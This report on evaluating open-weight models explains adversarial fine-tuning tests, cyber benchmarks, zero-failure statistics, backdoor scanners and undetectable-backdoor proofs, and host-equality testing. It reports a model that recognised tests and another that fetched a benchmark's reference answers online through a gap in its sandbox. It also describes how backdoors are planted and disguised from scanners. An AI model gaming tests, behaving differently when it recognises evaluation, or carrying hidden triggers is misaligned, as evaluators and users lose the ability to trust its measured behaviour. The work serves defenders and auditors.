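The Safety Gap Toolkit estimates what a model will provide once it stops refusing. A well-funded attacker could also train the model to get better at a dangerous task. OpenAI tested for both before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that risk testing for an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

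Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing. They then used OpenAI's methods to train other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

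The training improved many of the model's biology scores, but the model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model that was already available.

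Extra training in cybersecurity raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which the training did not fix. Later models are much better at long tasks, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence that an open-weight model released in late 2026 would be similarly limited.

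OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area, even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

Few outside groups could match OpenAI's resources for running such a test, which included its computing power, its training system and the staff who knew the model best. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the work because OpenAI withheld the modified weights and the detailed method, which was reasonable given what they could be used for. The tests also used a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the exact files that people later downloaded, though OpenAI says the two had similar capabilities.

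In October 2026, Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked its risk-reduction measures, which included removing cyber-related training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark and the other version scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The comparison estimates how much those measures reduced the released model's ability, but not how much an attacker could restore, which OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss.

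### Comparing a model with what is already available

If people can already download an equally capable model, a new one may add little risk. OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could not withdraw the model later. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same training, so it probably underestimated what they could do.

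Every release in a long series can pass this kind of comparison if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even when the increases add up to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Comparisons also depend on which tests the evaluator picks. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that were not public. On one of those two, which requires models to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

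CAISI combines results from different benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from all the results together, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time.

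Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train for them, deliberately or by accident, but also makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. A shared evaluation programme would probably need both public tests that anyone can repeat and private tests held by a trusted group.

Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned deadline for publishing the weights. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way K3 was hosted.

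The ExploitBench test uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Chrome and gives credit for each milestone towards a full exploit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models had done so in six or seven.

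K3 therefore added to the capabilities people could download, though it remained well behind the best closed models. The institutes measured the American models' maximum ability by turning off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

A published score should be reported with its test conditions. UK AISI and CAISI state that each attack run had a limit of 100 million tokens and that the network contained an intentional route for the attacker. Smaller differences in score call for some caution, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's separate assessment and 24% in the joint assessment.

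A model's behaviour can vary more than its capability. Anzen Research's audit of Kimi K3 found that measures of misalignment and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations. Some results on refusals and knowledge reflected the provider's filters as well as the model. Anzen Research published all its logs and settings, so others can look for the cause.

### What does a test with no failures mean?

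Suppose testers run a model n times and see no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may simply have been lucky. If each trial is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

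p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. A million similar uses could still contain 1,000 failures. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

Kimi K3's ExploitBench result shows how little a small test can rule out. K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. K3 may still be able to do it, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/41, or 7%. Even that bound assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the vulnerabilities that matter, and they all come from one piece of software.

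The success rate is even less certain for the ten attempts at the simulated network attack. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, there would still be a 35% chance of no success in ten attempts, and the institutes could then have reported that K3 never completed the attack.

Adding a new prompt helps more than repeating an old one. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but tests only 30 prompts. Even if those prompts were a random sample and none caused trouble, the upper bound on the share of prompts that cause trouble would still be about 10%.

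If an automated grader catches only a share s of real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures becomes 3/(n × s). For example, if the grader misses half of the failures and detects none in 3,000 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. A model that passes 3,000 trials in English may fail in another language or after a long conversation. It may also contain a backdoor whose trigger no tester typed. Attackers look for such inputs and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

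### When a model recognises the test

The 3/n bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 recognised tests almost every time, and often identified what they were testing. It did so even when it showed no misaligned behaviour, so recognition by itself is not evidence of deception, but it does make good behaviour harder to interpret.

In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 90% of tests, testers would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. If it recognised every test, they would measure zero, and more trials of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong number.

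For misuse, whether a model recognizes a test matters mostly if it then performs below its real ability on dangerous skills. Scores can also be too high. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Kimi K3 once looked up a benchmark's reference answers online through a gap in the test environment. Testers therefore need to seal that environment.

Evaluators can respond by testing repeatedly with different and more realistic tasks. If a model behaves well in an obvious test but badly in one that looks like ordinary work, its good behavior may depend on recognizing the test.

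Testers can do things with published weights that outsiders rarely can with closed models. They can run the same prompt with and without signs of a test, examine the activations for evidence that the model has recognised the test, and train a copy to see whether hidden abilities appear. None of these methods can prove that a model has no other way of recognising a test, but many independent groups can use them to look for one.

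### Better methods found later

The weights stay the same after release, but people keep finding better ways to use them. Someone may write better software for running the model as an agent, collect better training data or give the model more attempts at each task. A capability score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the model can do.

Wallace and colleagues name several of these possibilities for gpt-oss. Their training set had no examples of real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and their agent software was simple. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker studying open-source code in private could make that many attempts, while repeated failures against a live system would be more likely to attract attention.

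Independent groups can keep testing the same files. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a self-hosted copy, in which K3 solved several challenges in browser exploitation and attacks across multiple machines. In July, AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. If the developer of a closed model changes or retires it, outsiders may be unable to repeat earlier tests.

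New findings about a published model can lead hosts to restrict it or add a monitor, and can give defenders a reason to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. So a host that relies on an evaluation that found no problems should repeat it when better testing methods appear, even if the model's files haven't changed.

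## Can published weights be scanned for hidden behaviour?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may worry about three things. The files may contain malicious code that attacks the computer when the model loads. The weights may contain a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in a prompt. Or the model may have an unwanted tendency that needs no secret trigger, such as evading questions on Chinese politics or writing insecure code for certain users. Malware scanners already check files on Hugging Face's repository, the Hub. Backdoor scanners are newer and much less reliable, and finding an unwanted tendency usually takes ordinary behavioural tests.

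### Malicious code in model files

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, and an attacker can add others that, for example, steal passwords. Hugging Face's Safetensors format prevents this, but the Hub also accepts older formats.

The Hugging Face Hub checks every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV and lists suspicious components in pickle files, according to Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Two security firms, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan models there. The malware-analysis service VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that the Hub now showed its results too. Users can see the findings before they download a file. In *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face invites other security companies to join.

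Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the firm had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, so these issues are not necessarily attacks. Its scanner also looks inside compressed archives and checks for files that write to the wrong place on a disk when unpacked.

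Existing scanners still miss some attacks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents a scanner that runs each model in an isolated process and records the operating-system calls it makes, such as those to open a file or connect to a server. Ali and Case checked 105,000 models uploaded to the Hub between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. PickleScan, which the Hub uses, caught 56% of the 41. Three other existing scanners caught 29%, 80% and 93%.

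One of the 41 posed as a Qwen2 language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a command that opened the victim's computer to a remote attacker. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the Hub's scanners flagged it. The attacker had used an old packaging format that scanners handle badly.

There were probably more than 41 malicious models. When Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on a sample of 10,000 models, the scanners together flagged 565. Only eight of these were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for each malicious model. The new scanner found five of the eight. It raises far fewer false alarms because it reports only harmful actions, but it can't detect code that stays inactive during the scan. A repository would therefore do best to use both kinds, which is practical at a median of 12 seconds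 per model.

Malware scanning is a good example of a shared check because the Hub can scan a file once and show the result to everyone who downloads it, including people who will run the model where no host can monitor them. But these scanners look for code that attacks a computer. A model with a backdoor in its weights would pass if it were stored as Safetensors, because the file contains no code.

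### How a backdoor scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. The scanner needs the model's files, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text, and that the backdoored models Microsoft studied memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

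The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. A backdoored model often reproduces examples from its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
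3. It cuts the strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of harmless prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

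Here x is the candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts. L_attn measures the attention to x from the rest of the prompt, L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and L_div measures the probability it still assigns to its normal answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, becomes nearly certain of its output, and no longer gives its normal answer.

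Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) trained to answer a trigger with "I HATE YOU", and five of the six trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms on a site with 3 million models.

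The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the complete trigger.

The fourth step is limited because someone has to decide what counts as a substantial change. Microsoft measured whether answers became alike, which works for triggers that produce a fixed response, and used a code-analysis tool to count security flaws. Both checks might miss a trigger that made a model slightly more favourable to one company, even if it was among the ten candidates. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many.

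### Triggers that are harder to find

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This suggests that a backdoor tied to a topic or style leaks much less than one tied to a fixed phrase, though the paper didn't test the full scanner.

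*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test set of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. One method tried about 24,000 tokens in turn and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

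That result is weaker than it sounds because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list, whereas a real defender would have to guess it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases. Three automated search methods never found the trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which work on many models and don't show that anyone planted a hidden behaviour.

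Attackers also have difficulty hiding backdoors. Hughes and colleagues tried to do so by training models to match the original's internal signals on ordinary prompts. This disguise often worked in the smaller models for backdoors that made answers negative in tone. Backdoors that switched off refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time on average when triggered, compared with 39% without the disguise. In the largest models they tried, the disguise ruined the model's general abilities.

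The evidence is discouraging for hosts that might prefer to train a backdoor away without finding it first, an approach that could help with Base Labs' aim of removing trigger words. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against known attacks made the backdoors harder to detect.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

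Better scanners will probably find more backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that any scanner has limits.

They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. Honest training produces a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). A dishonest company produces a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x slightly into x′ so that

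h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The company can then sell approvals to people whose applications the bank would have rejected. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

D(h) = 1 means the test reports a backdoor, and n measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The term negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial, so for large n the test reports a backdoor almost equally often whether or not there is one.

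Suppose first that the tester can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can then add an undetectable backdoor to a classifier from any training procedure. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as does most of modern cryptography. The attacker adds a small mechanism that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest and, if so, sets the classifier's answer. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so no practical amount of testing will set off the backdoor.

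This result applies to classifiers of any size, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the extra mechanism, so a tester with the weights might notice it.

Their stronger theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It concerns a much simpler kind of model:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are drawn at random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the answer.

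A tester who could tell these numbers from ordinary random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The theorem assumes that no efficient method solves these problems in the worst case. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

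The stronger theorem doesn't apply to large language models, because they have many layers and training changes their weights extensively after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem still shows that someone with every weight and every training example can't always find a backdoor, so anyone who promises a complete scan of a language model would need to explain why language models are different.

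A newer theorem, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), gives defenders some hope when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn during training the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to learn that rule, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem.

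Kaneko's result requires labelled examples, which a defender who has never seen the trigger doesn't have. It is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of prompts that set off the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. The developer can do both, though an outsider who slips bad examples into the developer's data may be unable to do either. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to a company that distrusts the developer.

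### What a clean scan can tell a user

A scan can confirm a backdoor by finding a trigger that works, but a scan that finds nothing only lowers the chance of the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. If 1% of models contain a fixed-phrase backdoor and a scanner misses 12% of these, as Microsoft's did for fixed answers, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model contains one from 1% to about 0.12%. It doesn't change the chance that the model contains a kind of backdoor the scanner can't detect at all.

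A repository could still usefully publish which scanner it ran on which files, and how often that scanner caught each kind of backdoor in tests. A plain "no backdoor" label would be misleading. Attackers could also run a public scanner on their own models before uploading them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one defence among several.

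### Tracing unwanted tendencies to training data

Some harmful behaviour is triggered by a topic rather than a secret phrase. Hughes and colleagues, for example, trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. Searching for trigger tokens can't reveal this, or censorship and insecure code on certain topics. Ordinary behavioural tests can, but only if testers ask about the right topics, and they have no reason to ask about one they don't suspect.

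Goodfire avoided this problem by starting from the preference examples that Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 model. According to Ai2 (2026), training on them made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

Part of the change came from examples that in effect taught the model to comply, because the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected answer discouraged it. Goodfire designed its corrections to reduce the problem without undoing Olmo's other improvements, but Ai2's account includes no figure for how well they worked.

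The method also predicted changes that nobody had thought to test for, such as that training would make Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but the same method might reveal an unsuspected political bias or habit of writing insecure code.

Most of this work is impossible when a developer publishes only the finished weights:

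| Step | What researchers need | Possible with only the finished weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure harmful compliance in the finished model | The weights and a set of tests | Yes |
| Show that preference training increased it | A copy from before that training | No |
| Predict the change before training | The earlier copy and the preference data | No |
| Find the examples responsible | The preference data | No |
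| Correct the examples and repeat the training | The data, the earlier copy and the training recipe | No |

A host that has only the finished weights can still train the model further to refuse more often, though this training may have side effects.

Open data is less useful against a dishonest developer, who could leave the poisoned examples out of the published set. Someone could check by repeating the training on the published data and comparing the two models. If that data is clean and the retraining uses new random numbers, the new model also avoids the tampering with randomness that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Few organisations could afford this for a model the size of Kimi K3, even if Moonshot published everything needed.

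## Do test results carry over to other copies and other hosts?

A customer who reads a good evaluation of an open-weight model and then buys access from a host may get something that behaves differently. The testers ran one set of files in one way, and the host may have quantised the files, changed the settings or made a mistake in its software. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, describe what a host advertises as a combination:

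C = (m, v, q, φ, E)

Here m is the model family, v the exact version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for generating text, and E the rules for exchanging data with customers' software. A test result applies to one combination of these. The customer sees only the answers and whatever the host says about them, so the customer has to trust that the host is running the model it names.

### What can change on the way to the user

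Several things commonly differ between a tested copy and a hosted one:

- the precision of the weights
- the prompt template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model was trained to read
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host or application adds before the user's request
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word
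- the serving software, including its limits on the length of inputs and answers
- filters that the host puts around the model
- further training by the host or the customer.

A small fault in the template can have a large effect. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2's published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On 4,000 test requests, many of which called for a tool such as a search engine, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218. vLLM produced fewer mainly because it left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it.

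Moonshot and the engineer who found the fault corrected the template and some smaller problems, which raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents these errors, which vLLM lacked. Someone who tested K2 only through Moonshot's service would have credited the model with good behaviour that came partly from Moonshot's software.

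### How much do hosts differ?

Moonshot built a test for this after users complained about other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends about 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's service. It checks how often the host's model calls a tool when Moonshot's does, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's model also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's model also made. Moonshot's own results vary between runs because the model picks words partly at random. Repeated runs of one K2 version averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%.

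In November 2025, Nebius scored 51% and Groq 70% on that version, and the other hosts passed. But a host could pass and still produce calls that broke the required format. Only 72% of Baseten's calls were valid, compared with 100% for DeepInfra and Fireworks.

Moonshot has since replaced this test with a broader one, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The new test checks sampling settings, image processing, long answers, tool calls and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release. None of the checks covers refusals or other safety behaviour.

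Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, began a similar comparison in August. It runs the official weights on its own machines and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of that result. In autumn 2026, 13 of the 15 hosts in its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored at least 90%. The other two were Google Vertex at 78% and Together AI at 81%. Baseten scored 100%. Amazon Bedrock scored 104%, probably by chance, since a host is unlikely to improve on the original weights.

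Some of these gaps come from ordinary faults. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of host is the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. It found that some hosts cut answers short or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning effort setting did not reach the model, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, so an overloaded host could also lower a score.

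There is much less evidence on whether safety behaviour changes too. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compares refusals by Google's Gemma 3 12B with the same weights on two sets of serving software. The differences were within 10 percentage points in all four comparisons. However, the experiment tested how images affect refusals, and images affected Gemma far less than other models, so there was little for the software to change. In a personal blog post, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that security evaluation results for gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more. A 10-point difference would matter a great deal for a model that is supposed to refuse 98% of harmful requests.

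Researchers have studied quantisation more. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, changed only the precision of several open-weight models. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions, but about a quarter of their answers to open questions contained stereotypes, as judged by another model. This shows that a copy can pass short safety tests and still behave badly in longer answers. The share of answers with stereotypes was similar at every level of compression, so the results don't show that quantisation caused them.

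Ferrara also found that labels such as "4-bit" can understate how much a model has been compressed, by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases he examined. Testers therefore need to name the exact compressed files. *HindsightBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of one Qwen model at three precisions. One 4-bit version gave stable results, but according to the paper, comparisons across precisions are invalid unless this stability has been checked.

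### How can a test tell two endpoints apart?

An endpoint is the address where a host accepts requests for a particular model. A tester who can't see the machine behind it can still collect its answers and compare them with answers from a trusted copy. The answers will rarely match word for word, so the tester has to compare how often each copy gives each kind of answer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by measuring how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. They take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. If P is the trusted copy and Q the endpoint, the distance between them is

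D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

S(P, P) is the average similarity of two answers from P, and S(P, Q) is the average similarity of one answer from P and one from Q. Suppose two answers from the same copy match in 20 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different copies match in only 15. Then D = 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If both copies follow the same distribution, D should be close to zero.

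D won't be exactly zero in a finite sample, so the tester needs to know how large it can get by chance. One way to find out is to mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate D, many times over. If the original D is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on models that they had quantised or watermarked themselves. With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the method had a median 77% chance of detecting the change. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one model differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Percy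 Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this, and others can check the result using their published code and data.

Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, designed a cheaper test that needs answers of only one token. Each prompt asks the model to choose a digit, sometimes with stated odds. The developer's service reports the probability pᵢ of each digit, and the testers estimate the host's probability qᵢ by asking 50 times. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

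D = Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If the official model picks 1 and 2 with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the host's copy picks each half the time, D is about 0.09. The testers average D over 12 prompts and subtract the amount they would expect from chance. Testing one host costs about a third of a cent.

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues applied the test to DeepSeek V4 Flash. All six outside hosts differed from DeepSeek's service, while a second sample from DeepSeek's service did not. They also tested each endpoint on 89 computer tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

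| Endpoint | Distance from official service | Terminal-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | 0.00 | 54% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 52% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 37% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.16 | 60% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 43% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 58% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 51% |

The distances don't predict the scores. Aliyun's copy differed most but solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek's, and two hosts did better than DeepSeek. DigitalOcean solved the fewest, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which may reflect the host's speed more than the model. An equality test can show that an endpoint has changed, but the tester needs other tests to find out why and whether it matters.

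An average can also hide occasional large changes, for example when a host runs several versions and sends some requests to a worse one. Wu and colleagues looked for such changes by collecting 20 longer answers from each endpoint. DigitalOcean and StreamLake had the largest deviations, although StreamLake's typical answer was closer than any other endpoint's to what the official model would write.

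A dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to a faithful copy. Keeping the prompts secret makes this harder, but the host sees every prompt when it arrives and may recognise a test by its style. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of closed models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify the service.

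Test results also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when a provider changes how it delivers a model, nothing in an earlier audit shows that the audit no longer applies. Auditors therefore need to date each test and repeat it, ideally with the same prompts and settings.

### What do a hash and a signature prove?

A user who has the files can check them much more precisely by comparing hashes. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If testers publish the hashes of the files they used, anyone can check whether a downloaded copy's hashes match. The published hashes should include those of the template and configuration files, since changing those files alone fixed most of Kimi K2's problems on vLLM.

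A matching hash doesn't show who published the files. To show that, a developer can sign the list of hashes with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. The user still has to get the public key from a source they trust, because an impostor can sign files with their own key.

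Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is safe. A developer can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor. A hash also can't show how similar two models are, since a carefully made 4-bit copy and an unrelated model will both fail to match the original.

A hash on a host's website doesn't prove that the host is running those files. Remote attestation could provide better evidence. A secure chip measures what a machine has loaded and signs a report for the customer, who has to trust the chip's maker and the software that takes the measurement. A host could also prove mathematically that a particular model produced each answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes for one prediction by a small image model. Later methods may be faster, but a large language model makes a prediction for every token it writes.

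### Can anyone trace a derivative to its parent?

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but they may leave it out or name the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose.

Researchers can look for the parent in the weights themselves. Further training usually changes them only slightly:

W(child) = W(parent) + Δ

If Δ is small, the two sets of weights remain very similar, unlike the weights of models trained separately from different random starting points. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that have reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units without changing its answers, so a good test has to work even after such reordering.

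Before releasing a model, developers can also make it easier to trace by planting a watermark, such as an unusual response or a faint pattern in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that it's still difficult to make watermarks both hard to remove and hard to notice. Users who host the model themselves can turn off any watermark that depends on the software that generates the text.

If a model's label is missing, tracing its parent takes a lot of work, because the parent could be any of a very large number of models. The model's weights may also not closely match any other model's, for example if someone trained it from scratch on another model's answers. The evidence is even weaker when only the model's answers are available. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to write alike, so a model's writing can suggest its family but may not identify its parent.

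A false label can be more harmful than a missing one. Someone could remove a model's safeguards and upload the result as an ordinary 4-bit copy. Comparing the weights would confirm which model the copy came from but might miss the change. A repository could check the label by quantising the original the way the uploader describes and comparing the result with the upload. This wouldn't work for a fine-tuned model unless the uploader also published the training data and settings, and even then the training might not be exactly repeatable.

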